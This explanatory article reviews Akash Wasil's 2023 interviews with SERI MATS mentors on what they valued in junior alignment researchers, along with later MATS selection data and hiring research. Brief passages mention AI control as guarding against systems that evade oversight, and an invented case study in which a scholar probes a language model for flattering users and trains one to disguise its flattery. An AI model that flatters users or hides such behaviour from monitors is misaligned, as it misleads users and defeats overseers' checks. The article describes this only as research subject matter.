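# What SERI MATS mentors said they value in junior alignment researchers: Akash Wasil's 2023 interviews

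## The programme and the seven interviews

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to avoid catastrophe if they do not. In February 2023 Akash Wasil, a contractor for the alignment training programme SERI MATS, published a short summary of interviews with seven of its current and former mentors about the qualities they valued most in junior researchers. The mentors often talked about persistence, resourcefulness and communication. Readers soon disagreed about how much these traits matter compared with raw intelligence.

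The alignment problem arises because developers can rarely write down everything they want from an AI system. They instead train it towards a stand-in, such as the approval of human raters, and the system may learn to win approval in ways that nobody wanted. Researchers have proposed many approaches, but in 2022 they had no agreed method that a newcomer could learn from a textbook. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety research, a slightly wider category, at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022. Newcomers therefore had to learn most of what they needed from a few hundred people. Any of those people who agreed to supervise someone gave up research time to do it, so the field cared which newcomers it took.

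### SERI MATS in 2022

The programme began in late 2021 as a trial with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Each participant finished the trial by writing a distilled and expanded version of an existing piece of research, usually a forum post, according to the organisers' *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (the "SERI" in the name) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, ran a much larger second round in summer 2022. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 participants, then called scholars, and seven mentors from organisations including OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The funder Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists three grants for this round totalling $1,008,127, or about $32,500 per scholar, not counting any money from elsewhere.

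The organisers announced the summer plan in April in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022). For four weeks, scholars would read and discuss one research agenda from home for about ten hours a week. They would then do a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor to test whether they and the mentor suited each other. If it went well, they would move to Berkeley for eight weeks of intensive research, with housing and an office provided. Scholars would receive $6,000 for the reading and the sprint and another $16,000 at the end. The organisers preferred scholars to work on the mentor's agenda during the first months and leave their own ideas for later, partly so that they could be useful to the mentor as research assistants.

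One reader of the announcement objected to the sprint because a driven undergraduate might not risk a summer on a place they could lose after two weeks. The reader argued that shorter trials with two or three mentors would lower the risk. The objection also matters for the interviews, because people who dislike uncertainty may never have joined the group that the mentors later described.

Less is on record about the Autumn 2022 cohort. MATS's *Dane Sherburn* describes one member, Sherburn, who was mentored by William Saunders of OpenAI and tied for first place at a workshop with a poster on getting AI models to criticise step-by-step reasoning about arithmetic. In October 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for office space and operations in London. According to *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*, the money was for extending a cohort that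 had started in Berkeley. The autumn cohort may have been that extension, at least in part.

Mentors largely chose their own scholars. For the summer round, each mentor wrote questions that would be enough to identify people they would be happy to supervise. Candidates could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions separately. About a third of applicants got in. The organisers wanted people who knew the field at the level of an introductory course, had done some technical research and were strongly motivated to pursue a career in alignment.

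In *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (October 2022), the organisers warned applicants for the following round that some of the questions were "quite hard". Applicants to one stream (a group of scholars working under one mentor or mentoring team) had to attempt at least one of two problem sets, one of which invited them to solve alignment itself under some simplifying assumptions.

The organisers explained their strict filtering in April 2022: "We believe that our limiting constraint is mentor time." They added that they would rather turn away a strong candidate than admit a weak one. A year later, in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil, Smith and colleagues repeated the argument and added that they expected a few exceptional people to account for most of the programme's effect, so the application process had to distinguish very good candidates from good ones. One mentor that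 year found no applicant who met the standard and took nobody.

The organisers promised scholars in the winter round one to two hours a week with their mentor. If summer mentors kept a similar pace, each scholar had eight to sixteen hours of meetings over the eight weeks in Berkeley. MATS staff wrote in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (May 2023) that scholars had far more contact with their peers than with their mentors.

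MATS is now an independent fellowship that takes applications in seven tracks, from empirical research to biosecurity. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts a cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

### What Wasil asked

Wasil did the interviews as paid work for the programme but published the summary in his own name and noted that the views were not necessarily those of SERI MATS. He had previously been a PhD student in clinical psychology.

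Wasil had also been asking other researchers a similar question. His 2022 post *Four questions I ask AI safety researchers* lists what he asked nearly everyone he met in the field. He first asked what they were working on and how it would help, then had them explain the alignment problem, and their part in solving it, as they would to a smart high school student. His third question was what would happen next if their whole research programme succeeded. His fourth was which qualities they looked for in promising safety researchers, "beyond general intelligence", and he used the answers to think about how the field should recruit and train people.

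That wording takes intelligence off the table before the other person has spoken. The questions Wasil later published from the MATS interviews contain no such exclusion. They fall into three groups:

- Who were the mentor's most promising scholars, what made them stand out, and what was impressive about them?
- Which important qualities or skills were missing from most MATS scholars?
- What did the mentor's own scholars most lack, and what would have made them more impactful?

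Wasil introduced these as examples ("questions like"), so he may have asked others, and he did not publish his follow-up questions.

In these interviews, a mentor thinks back over a cohort, picks out the one or two scholars who did best, and tries to say how they differed from the rest. An advantage over asking mentors to describe an ideal researcher is that they have in mind particular people they have watched work. But the method can miss skills that all the scholars shared. If every scholar in a stream could program well, programming would not come up as a strength of the best scholars or as something the others lacked, however much the work depended on it.

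The seven mentors had 31 scholars between them, an average of four to five each, so a mentor asked about "most promising scholars" may have been comparing one person with only three or four others. Mentors also didn't see much of the relevant behaviour. A mentor who met a scholar for an hour or two a week would seldom have been present to see whether the scholar emailed someone for help when stuck. The mentor would have heard about it afterwards or inferred it from the state of the project at the next meeting. Such inferences are prone to hindsight bias, because it is easy to remember a scholar as persistent once their project has gone well.

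In the same May 2023 post, MATS staff wrote that it is sometimes hard to pick out the truly promising researchers in two months. They gave this as a reason for offering a four-month extension beyond the eight weeks.

### How much seven interviews can bear

Wasil's brief summary leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it. He did not name the seven mentors, explain how he chose them, or provide transcripts. He wrote of "some" mentors or "many" scholars without saying how many mentors gave each answer. He also did not compare the mentors' judgments with what their scholars went on to do, and in February 2023 he could hardly have done so. The summer cohort had finished only about five months earlier, and MATS staff later wrote, in the discussion under *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, that a scholar's research and career are difficult to evaluate until about three to twelve months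 after the programme.

Wasil was surprised at how often the mentors talked about social skills, mental health and motivation. Given his training in clinical psychology, he wondered whether he was somehow "fishing" for such answers. But he noted that mentors often listed these subjects among their first three answers even when he asked very open-ended questions.

The reply partly addresses the worry, because a mentor who brings up motivation in answer to a neutral question did not get the idea from the question. But an interviewer also decides which remarks to follow up, what to write down and how to group the remarks, and a psychologist might do all of that differently from an engineer. The usual check is to have a second person sort the same transcripts without seeing the first person's categories, but nobody outside the project could do that here.

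In April 2022 the programme's organisers had written that many potential alignment researchers were held back by "mundane barriers", such as a lack of contacts, peers or money, rather than by a lack of innate talent. A list of habits that people can learn suited that view. Wasil was not a disinterested outsider, though nothing in his summary suggests that the programme influenced what he reported.

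Even a random sample of seven would give only a rough estimate of how many mentors value a given trait. Suppose Wasil had drawn his seven mentors at random from a very large pool and five of them (71%) had named a certain trait. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all mentors who would name it runs from about 29% to about 96%. If the true share were 29%, a random seven would include five or more such mentors about one time in forty. If it were 96%, a random seven would include five or fewer, again about one time in forty. The apparent majority is therefore compatible with fewer than a third of all mentors naming the trait, or nearly all of them.

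The actual pool of mentors was small, which helps for some purposes. Summer 2022 had seven mentors. Wasil did not say that he interviewed those seven, and he drew on the autumn cohort too, but he may well have reached most of the people who had supervised anyone by then. Suppose there were ten such mentors, and five of the seven he interviewed named a given trait. Even without knowing the views of the other three, we could say that between five and eight of the ten would have named it. This range requires no sampling theory and is much narrower than an estimate for a large pool would be.

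That range applies only to those ten people, who were describing the scholars they supervised in 2022. MATS's *Winter 2023* reports 17 mentors and 58 participants for the following winter, along with new staff who coached scholars. Today's mentors, who number about a hundred, cover fields that the 2022 programme did not, so Wasil's seven cannot be treated as a random sample of today's mentors.

Exact counts would in any case have understated how far the mentors agreed, because Wasil asked open questions. A mentor who never mentioned communication might have readily endorsed it if Wasil had brought it up. When several mentors volunteered the same trait, that is fair evidence that it was on their minds, but their silence about another trait is much weaker evidence that they thought it unimportant.

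## The five qualities the mentors named

Wasil sorted the mentors' answers under five headings: endurance, happiness and perseverance; hustle and resourcefulness; strong and concrete models of AI safety; expertise in machine learning and language models; and research communication. He numbered the headings but did not say whether the order reflected their importance.

### Keeping going and getting unstuck

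The mentors said that many scholars became discouraged if they did not quickly find a promising research direction, or if the first one or two they explored did not work out. The most promising scholars stayed curious and energetic even without a clear direction.

Giving up after two failures is a mistake partly because two failures are weak evidence about the scholar. Suppose, for illustration, that one research direction in four turns out well and each takes two weeks to test. Then 56% of scholars will see their first two directions fail, even if they all choose and work equally well. Stopping after two directions gives a scholar a 44% chance overall of finding a good one, while using the full eight weeks in Berkeley to test up to four raises it to 68%. Mentors can do little to keep a scholar going between weekly meetings.

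Wasil put happiness under the same heading without explaining it separately, presumably because miserable people find it harder to keep going. A commenter on his summary, *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* (2023), proposed adding emotional stability, meaning the ability to accept that the world may be doomed without breaking down. That is a somewhat different demand, since a researcher could recover easily from a failed experiment and still find the subject overwhelming.

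Scholars showed hustle and resourcefulness in what they did when they were stuck. Many did not know what to do, but the promising ones read related work, emailed people, looked for a relevant Discord server (an online chat group), browsed Twitter, and contacted other scholars and safety researchers.

Wasil picked out two parts of this quality. The first was the ability to ask for help. Many scholars wasted a lot of time trying to work things out alone, while the best often found another scholar or a researcher elsewhere in Berkeley who could help, which also saved their mentors time. The second was getting to know fellow scholars. Many rarely interacted with anyone else in their stream or the programme, but some of the best formed mutually helpful relationships.

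Scholars can easily underestimate how much time they lose by not asking for help. A scholar who gets stuck at a random moment and saves the problem for a weekly meeting will wait three and a half days on average. If this happens every week and the scholar has nothing else useful to do in the meantime, they will spend half the programme waiting. Asking too early takes up someone else's time and gives the scholar less practice at solving problems, but the mentors evidently thought that most scholars asked too little.

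MATS now arranges much of the contact that scholars in 2022 had to seek out. *Applying to MATS* describes full-time community managers, weekly social events and weekly lightning talks in which participants share their research interests. These make it easier to find out who knows about a subject, though a shy participant still has to ask them.

### Models of AI safety, and how people acquire them

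The third quality was strong and concrete models of AI safety. A model here is a person's detailed picture of how AI could cause harm and which research would help. It lets a scholar judge whether a result matters or an experiment is worth another week of work without waiting for the mentor. The mentors considered such models important and hard to acquire, but disagreed about how to acquire them.

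Some mentors said people often don't develop good models until they have talked with others who have them and spent a lot of time trying to solve problems. Others emphasized thinking about the problem for yourself. One mentor thought the best way to develop good models was to work closely with a mentor who already had them, and that there was no good substitute for talking to mentors. Mentors also said scholars undervalued reading, since many researchers have written up how they think.

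A scholar could follow all of these routes in the same week, so the disagreement matters more for the field than for any one scholar. If only close work with a mentor produces good models, the number of mentors limits how many people can acquire them. A capable person far from Berkeley can make a lot of progress alone if reading and solitary thought are mostly enough. The interviews cannot settle this, because nobody compared scholars who had taken different routes. The mentors' own histories may not help much either, since someone who entered the field when there were few people to talk to may have learned by thinking alone for lack of an alternative.

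One mentor in the summer 2022 programme used several methods to train about a dozen people. Participants played an "alignment game tree", in which they proposed solutions to the alignment problem, broke them, patched them and broke them again. They spent two days on an exercise called "train a shoulder John", which, judging by its name, taught them to imagine the mentor's reactions in his absence. They also argued in teams, and the mentor encouraged them to move on to new problems and strategies. He thought the stream's biggest success was the participants' faster progress towards mature views. This opinion is informed, but it comes from the person who designed the exercises and does not separate their individual effects.

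One commenter on Wasil's summary, who appears to have worked with the scholars, was consistently surprised by how little they read. The commenter had read one or two papers a day in decent detail as a graduate student, and still read three to five a week. They recommended reading much more, especially in neighbouring fields, and thought reading also improved a researcher's communication. Another reader replied that reading one or two papers a day in detail would leave them little time for anything else, and wondered whether they would get faster with practice.

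A mentor told Wasil that reading everything on the blog of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was "super valuable". The commenter who read so many papers had read all three of Christiano's blogs and also found them valuable, but did not recommend that others do the same. They thought the returns fell off strongly after the first one or two dozen posts, and that academic coursework or the main results in a scholar's own area would probably be far more useful. Another commenter, who was fairly sure they were the mentor Wasil had quoted, explained that they had meant only the blog on AI alignment. This narrowed the disagreement, and a newcomer could reasonably start with a dozen or two of Christiano's alignment posts and then turn to the literature on their own topic.

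Learning from experienced people carries the risk of adopting their conclusions without examining them. One reader of Wasil's summary regretted letting somebody persuade them that they could leave the thinking to more experienced people. MATS tried to address this risk by telling scholars to "download but don't defer", as *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* puts it. Scholars should learn their mentor's picture of the problem thoroughly but not accept it on the mentor's authority. One month into the in-person phase, each scholar had to submit a plan describing the threat they were addressing, how their project would help and what they would produce by when. MATS also tried to mix scholars from different streams in housing and discussion groups so that they would hear other views.

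One reader of that post worried more about too little deference. The reader argued that beginners who learn mainly from other beginners can fill a field with naive ideas, so they should at least start by learning from and deferring to experienced people. MATS replied that it generally did not accept scholars without mentors, because mentors' accumulated knowledge was so useful for producing strong, original researchers. Peer mentorship is limited for the same reason, since another scholar may be excellent at helping with a software bug but a poor judge of whether the project is worth doing.

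### Technical skill and the mentor's field

Expertise in machine learning and language models was the only one of the five qualities that Wasil explicitly tied to a mentor's field. Some mentors, especially those who researched large language models, valued machine-learning skills, a lot of experience playing around with language models, and good intuitions about how to word prompts. A scholar with these skills can run an experiment without needing the mentor to debug it, and can recognise when a badly worded prompt has caused a strange result.

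Wasil did not report that most scholars lacked technical skill, possibly because mentors selected for it. MATS staff wrote in May 2023 that mentors generally chose highly technically capable people already involved in AI or machine learning. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics.

Much later data, from summer 2026, show roughly how much technical demands vary between streams. A language model scored applicants on several skills, and each stream ranked the people who had applied to it. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) estimates how each score affected the chance that at least one stream in a group of similar streams would rank an applicant. The clearest result was for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system when it produces an answer. In those streams, a mathematics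 score one standard deviation higher multiplied an applicant's odds of being ranked by about 3.2, with the other scores held fixed. In streams that test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, the mathematics score made almost no difference.

Machine-learning engineering mattered to a similar, modest degree in both groups, and also in streams on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to evade oversight. MATS compared only streams that do empirical work, so this is consistent with Wasil's finding. A mentor whose scholars worked on pure theory could still care much less about engineering. The estimates are uncertain. The interpretability streams ranked only 41 of their 604 applicants, and for AI control the written conclusions describe a strong negative effect of mathematics, while the table shows a small positive one.

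The other qualities probably depended on the mentor too, though more on how the mentor worked than on the subject. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, by a participant in a later MATS cohort, explains that some mentors mostly want research engineers to run experiments for them, while others want something closer to research assistants who help develop an agenda. An engineer with a well-defined experiment has less need to tolerate weeks without a direction. Some current mentors also help scholars find a direction. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, mentors at the research organisation ARC discuss projects with each scholar and they choose one together, and in one large combined stream mentors pitch projects that scholars can join. Asking for help and explaining results clearly would be useful under almost any mentor.

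### Communication, and an invented fortnight

The last quality was the ability to explain research briefly, including what the scholar had done and what was holding them up. Some mentors felt that their limited meeting time would have been more useful if scholars had known how to put ideas succinctly, raise the most important points first and steer the conversation. In a one-hour meeting, a scholar who describes the week in ten minutes rather than 40 leaves the mentor 50 minutes to help instead of 20.

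An invented case may show how the five qualities work together. Ruth, a scholar, wants to detect when a language model flatters its users by agreeing with their mistakes. Over three weeks she tries two approaches, and both fail. She first asks the model to rate the honesty of its own answers, and it gives nearly all of them the same high rating. She then trains a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to tell flattering answers from honest ones. The probe does well on the examples she trained it on but no better than chance on new ones.

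Ruth is persistent, so she spends Monday trying to work out why the probe failed instead of wondering whether she belongs in research. By Tuesday evening she is stuck. She emails a researcher who wrote a paper on similar probes, but never gets a reply. Over lunch she describes the problem to another scholar, who notices that nearly all the flattering answers in her data are longer than the honest ones, so the probe may have learned to measure length. Ruth has the technical skill to check this quickly. She rewrites the examples so that the lengths match, tries several wordings of the prompts and retrains the probe by Friday. It now does somewhat better than chance on new examples.

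At Friday's meeting she starts with the result instead of recounting her week from Monday, which would take up most of the hour. She shows one graph and asks whether such a modest improvement is worth another week. She and her mentor spend the rest of the meeting on that question.

Ruth's model of AI safety matters most in the second week. She worries about an AI system that deceives people deliberately, which a probe that catches careless flattery might miss. So she stops trying to improve the score and tests the probe on a language model she has trained to disguise its flattery, and the probe fails. At the next meeting she has a third failed direction, a good idea of why it failed and a proposal for a fourth.

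Her mentor has now had two useful meetings with her. Unless Ruth mentions the lunch, the mentor may attribute the whole fortnight to clever thinking. The mentor would also find it hard to diagnose a worse fortnight. If Ruth had given up on Monday, told nobody she was stuck, or taken two weeks to retrain the probe, she would have arrived at the first meeting with no result. The mentor would have had to ask how she had spent the week to find out what she lacked.

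### The earlier list of seven traps

Wasil had already published advice on where newcomers go wrong. In September 2022 he and Thomas Larsen wrote *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, and he later put it alongside the mentor interviews in *Leveling Up* (2023), a collection for people with up to about two years' experience. The seven traps were:

- thinking that you must be up to date on the literature before contributing ideas
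- pursuing a substitute goal, such as getting better at machine learning, and losing sight of why
- assuming that you are stupid whenever you don't understand something
- rarely challenging how authority figures frame the problem
- treating a disagreement as a clash of intuitions and leaving it there, when you could turn the intuitions into hypotheses
- working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help to solve alignment
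- spending too long on degrees or on fundamental mathematics and computer science

Most of these are failures to build or use a good model of AI safety, the third quality the mentors named. Wasil and Larsen did recommend asking other people about confusing ideas, but none of their seven traps is about getting discouraged after a failed project or running a bad meeting. Wasil worried that he had fished for answers about motivation and mental health in the interviews. He was probably not just hearing his existing opinions repeated, because the list he and Larsen wrote a few months earlier had a different emphasis. The comparison is imperfect, since a list of common mistakes need not match a list of what the best people do well.

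The mentors thought scholars read too little, whereas Wasil and Larsen warned that reading all the literature first can make it harder to set aside other people's ideas. Wasil and Larsen acknowledged that someone could overcorrect in response to any of their warnings. A newcomer could follow both pieces of advice by writing down a rough idea of their own before reading other people's work on the problem.

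A commenter on the post about traps raised an objection that applies equally to the interviews. The commenter asked whether such advice would produce a productive field or just more people who resembled the researchers already considered successful. The commenter pointed out that nobody was close to solving alignment, so it was unclear how useful it was to be good at engaging with existing work. The mentors could tell Wasil which scholars had done well on the kinds of project they supervised, but they could not know whether those projects would matter.

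## Choosing researchers: these qualities or raw intelligence?

Junior researchers who talked to Wasil about what they lacked often worried that they were not smart enough, were not geniuses or had no PhD. The mentors had named other qualities. If their list is right, a programme that selects mainly for raw intelligence will pass over some of its best candidates. But if the mentors left intelligence out for some reason other than thinking it less important, the list could mislead anyone who uses it to choose researchers.

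### Were the mentors being polite?

One reader of Wasil's summary suspected that mentors find it uncomfortable to say their better scholars were smarter, even when it is true. The reader did not think this explained the whole difference between mentors and juniors. Wasil agreed that it could matter, but replied that mentors have socially acceptable ways to say "smarter", such as praising someone's reasoning, judgment or research taste (good judgment about which questions to pursue, how to test them and when to stop). He had listened for such praise and rarely heard it. The closest common answer was strong and concrete models of AI safety. Unlike his earlier question to other researchers, his questions to the mentors also did not set intelligence aside.

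Another reader argued that every quality on the list except the first, perseverance, is strongly correlated with intelligence. If so, the mentors may have been describing intelligence in more polite terms.

Research on hiring suggests how much these qualities might overlap with intelligence. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports correlations between tests of cognitive ability and other measures employers use. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Cognitive ability correlated 0.48 with job knowledge, 0.30 with structured interviews (in which every candidate answers the same planned questions) and only about 0.10 with personality. Expertise in machine learning is a kind of job knowledge, so smarter scholars probably have more of it on average. But a correlation of 0.48 means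 that cognitive ability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in job knowledge. If alignment research is at all similar, the five qualities the mentors named are not all the same trait.

### Bowman's preference, and its limits

Sam Bowman, who led a research group at New York University and had supervised or trained machine-learning researchers for about eight years, largely agreed with the mentors. In a comment on the summary, he wrote that juniors' worry about genius frustrated him more than anything else in efforts to bring people into alignment. He said that much of the active work, and even more of the hard-to-fill jobs, depended far more on the five qualities than on genius.

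Bowman would "pretty much always" hire someone at the 90th percentile on two or three of these qualities over someone at or below the 70th percentile on them who had a world-class result in the mathematics or informatics olympiad, or a verified IQ of 160. He preferred the first candidate even though only about one person in 30,000 has an IQ that high on the usual scale, while one candidate in ten is at or above the 90th percentile on any given quality.

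He was comparing only people who already tended to be interested in machine-learning alignment research and who, he assumed, could get above-average grades in a science or engineering degree at a top-100 university if they tried. He also thought that some important formal and theoretical areas very likely did need to recruit mostly for "something like 'genius'". This is one supervisor's judgment, and he gave no data on how his own hires had turned out.

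### What admission hides

Bowman's first limit suggests a statistical reason, called range restriction, why mentors might honestly not mention intelligence even if it matters a great deal among applicants. Once a programme has turned away most of the less intelligent applicants, the remaining scholars are fairly similar in intelligence, so other differences between them stand out more.

Let r be the correlation between intelligence and research performance among all applicants. Let u be the spread (standard deviation) of intelligence among those admitted, divided by its spread among applicants. If the programme selects on intelligence alone, the correlation among those admitted is

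r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.4, the numerator is 0.2 and the denominator is √0.79, or about 0.89. This makes r′ about 0.225, less than half the original correlation. Between two randomly chosen applicants, the more intelligent one would be the better researcher about 67% of the time. Between two admitted scholars, the figure would be roughly 57%, which a mentor who has supervised four or five people could not distinguish from chance.

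But u falls to 0.4 only under very strict selection. According to a table by Sackett and colleagues, admitting the top 10% on a trait cuts its spread to 0.41 of the original, while admitting the top 10% on another measure that correlates 0.5 with the trait cuts it only to 0.89. The summer 2022 mentors accepted about a third of applicants based on their answers to research questions, which probably correlated only weakly with intelligence. Range restriction of this kind would not have hidden much from them.

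A second effect arises because mentors weigh several strengths. They tend to admit less intelligent applicants only when those applicants have other strengths, which then help them during the programme. Suppose mentors admit the top 10% of applicants on an overall judgment that correlates 0.5 with intelligence and 0.5 with later performance. If intelligence and performance also correlate 0.5 among applicants, the correlation among scholars drops to about 0.37. Intelligence would still be one of the more visible differences between scholars.

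Selection could therefore partly explain why the mentors didn't mention intelligence, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Mentors may also have noticed perseverance and asking for help partly because the application process had done little to select for them, so scholars still varied widely in both. If so, the list is a better guide to what the application process missed than to what matters most in a researcher.

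### What predicts performance in other jobs

Employers have studied this problem for much longer than alignment programmes have. A standard 1998 summary put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, which made ability central to many hiring systems. Sackett and colleagues revised that figure to 0.31 and put structured interviews at 0.42, job knowledge tests at 0.40 and work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, at 0.33.

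The revision fixed an error in how earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction. They had estimated how much selection shrank the correlations in studies of applicants, then applied the same correction to studies of existing employees, which made up about 80% of the total. Employers had usually hired these employees by some other method, so their test scores had lost little of their spread, and the correction made ability look more predictive than it was.

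In a 2023 follow-up, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cited an analysis of 113 studies from this century that put ability's correlation with performance lower still, at 0.23. They also calculated that dropping ability from a combination of six measures reduced the combined correlation from 0.61 to 0.56. Structured interviews predicted performance best on average, but their correlations ranged from about 0.18 to 0.66 across most settings, so a badly designed interview may be of little use.

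Other personnel psychologists dispute the revision. Some argue that range restriction can be substantial among existing employees too, and one critic objected that the new estimates do not account for job complexity. That matters here because alignment research is more complex than most of the jobs in these studies. Sackett and colleagues wrote that ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people learn in training and higher education, though nobody had yet rechecked those figures for the same error. MATS scholars have about ten weeks to become familiar with a new field, so ability may well matter more for them than for the average employee. The hiring research still supports giving applicants a sample of the work to do.

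### How MATS chose its scholars

Many MATS mentors were already doing that. For the winter 2023–24 round, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported 429 applicants, of whom 15% got in. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, and most mentors set demanding questions or tasks. One asked for the applicant's favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical object that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked applicants to spend about ten hours working on a small open problem. He then took 30 people into a month of remote training that ended with a research sprint in pairs, and kept ten. Of the recorded methods, Nanda's comes closest to testing what the mentors told Wasil they valued, because people doing unfamiliar research with a partner will get stuck and have to do something about it.

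That winter MATS also paid for CodeSignal's general programming test. MATS had only enough tests for 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to choose who took one. Of the accepted scholars, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Some applicants with perfect scores were still rejected. One mentor turned down an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one, then said in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

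Only 10% of the scholars already had a PhD, which should reassure some of the juniors who worried about lacking one. They may also have underestimated their abilities. Halfway through the programme, mentors rated scholars on technical depth, breadth of knowledge, research taste and understanding of how their work would reduce risk, with average ratings between 6.9 and 7.4 out of 10. Rocket and colleagues found that mentors' ratings tended to be higher than the average of the scholars' self-ratings from the start and end of the programme. Mentors may simply have been generous about people they had picked, but they also knew better what a typical junior researcher can do.

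#### Did coding scores predict good work?

In *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026), MATS checked whether the coding test had picked out the scholars who did well in the three cohorts before summer 2026. In each cohort, a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one between 70% and 78% of the time. But among the 57 to 71 scholars per cohort with both a score and a mentor's evaluation, the correlations between the two were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS called this a robust finding and significant evidence against using the test to score applicants.

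The finding is weaker than it looks because it comes only from people who were admitted. Suppose again that mentors admit the top 10% of applicants on an overall judgment that correlates 0.5 with coding scores and 0.5 with later performance. A coding test that correlates 0.2 with performance among all applicants would then have a correlation of almost zero among scholars, because the low scorers who got in would be unusually good at something else. To find out how well the test predicts performance, MATS would have to admit some applicants without looking at their scores.

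#### Interviews, essays and references

An applicant to the summer 2024 round described interviews with several mentors, five of whom made offers. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Some mentors brainstormed research ideas, while others asked nothing and offered to answer the applicant's questions. The mentors were most interested in two projects on the applicant's CV, both close to current safety research, and paid little attention to the applicant's software engineering experience. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research relevant to the mentor mattered much more than other experience.

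Such interviews can test communication, and brainstorming gives some idea of a person's models of AI safety. Half an hour of friendly conversation is a weak test of whether someone perseveres or asks for help when stuck. A finished project on a CV is better evidence of both, though it may not show which contributor persevered.

In summer 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. About 2,200 people applied, and the programme made about 120 offers. A language model scored applicants for empirical research, with research skills weighted at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Intelligence was not a separate category, but MATS tells applicants that mentors look for evidence that they can learn quickly, which is close to what many people mean by intelligence.

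By autumn 2026, applicants for empirical work also took a test of research taste. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes it as a fictional scenario in which applicants proposed hypotheses and decided which to follow up first. The writer had no machine-learning experience on their CV and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, which seemed low compared with scores other people had posted. They applied to nine streams, and eight rejected them. OpenAI's safety team interviewed them, apparently mainly because of an essay that contained a detailed research proposal, and accepted them after they presented a paper and discussed their research interests.

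MATS contacted applicants' referees too. A referee who has worked with someone for a year has probably seen them get stuck many times, so references may be the programme's best evidence about the first two qualities on Wasil's list.

### Technical skill or an understanding of alignment

Two of the five qualities, strong models of AI safety and technical expertise, can favour different candidates. In 2025 a participant in two MATS cohorts argued that the programme had come to favour technical expertise too heavily. Most members of the later cohort were very concerned about AI causing a catastrophe, but some seemed never to have thought much about whether it could. The participant proposed a test, taken without the internet or a language model, on questions such as why an AI system might come to seek power. They thought someone with a deep understanding of alignment and no technical skill was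 worth more to the field than someone with the reverse.

One person replied that this might have been true when the field needed people to compare basic strategies, but that senior researchers now had more good ideas than they could carry out, and alignment experiments had become harder to run as AI systems grew more complicated. The same person added that someone with no technical skill would be "no more than an armchair theorist", and that mentors should choose whom they want.

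Another commenter replied that the shortage of senior researchers' time was not new, and recalled a cohort in which between a third and a half of the projects were on interpretability. The commenter thought the field would be worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into that area who couldn't judge how useful it was. The commenter also worried that some scholars might do good research in the programme and then go on to make AI more powerful.

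The first replier partly agreed, conceding that mentors may choose whoever will finish the current project and that a programme with so many applicants could select for long-term commitment without giving up much technical skill. With about 18 applicants for every offer in 2026, MATS has some room to ask for both. The case for testing understanding is strongest for people who will soon choose their own projects, since an engineer on a well-chosen project can rely on the mentor's judgment for a while.

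### What employers wanted in 2024 and 2025

MATS staff later interviewed a wider group about which people the field needed. In winter and spring 2024 they held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts, among others. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiments and often start new lines of research.
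- Iterators are strong experimenters who learn quickly from one result and move on to the next.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but do their best work as communicators and managers.

Most organisations wanted Iterators. Those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more, and few were looking for Connectors. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A field could badly need new directions even if no current employer was hiring people to propose them.

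Intelligence came up mainly in connection with Connectors. Some interviewees thought that measures of general intelligence were enough to identify a promising Connector, or that coding-test scores would carry over to reasoning about AI safety, but yams and colleagues write that this belief "was rare". The most widely supported method was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks. This somewhat narrows Bowman's exception for theoretical work, because few interviewees would have relied on a test score even where original thinking matters most. They could still have believed that high intelligence was necessary.

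In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that research taste was now perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Wasil had listened for praise of research taste in 2022 and rarely heard it. The difference may be due to who was interviewed and what they were asked, rather than a change of mind. MATS asked mostly employers and funders about hiring constraints and skill gaps, whereas Wasil asked mentors to compare scholars they had just supervised. A mentor can correct a scholar's poor choice of experiment at the next weekly meeting. The employers had too few senior people to do that for new staff, so they looked for people who could choose experiments well on their own.

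They also trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or that of a trusted colleague, more than credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references were little use because, as one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Organisations wanted mentors to rate departing fellows on a standard form covering research taste, speed, communication and independence, so that employers could compare ratings from different mentors. Some found three-month projects too short to tell independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Others would have liked four-week trials, which produce less research but let an employer see four or five times as many people.

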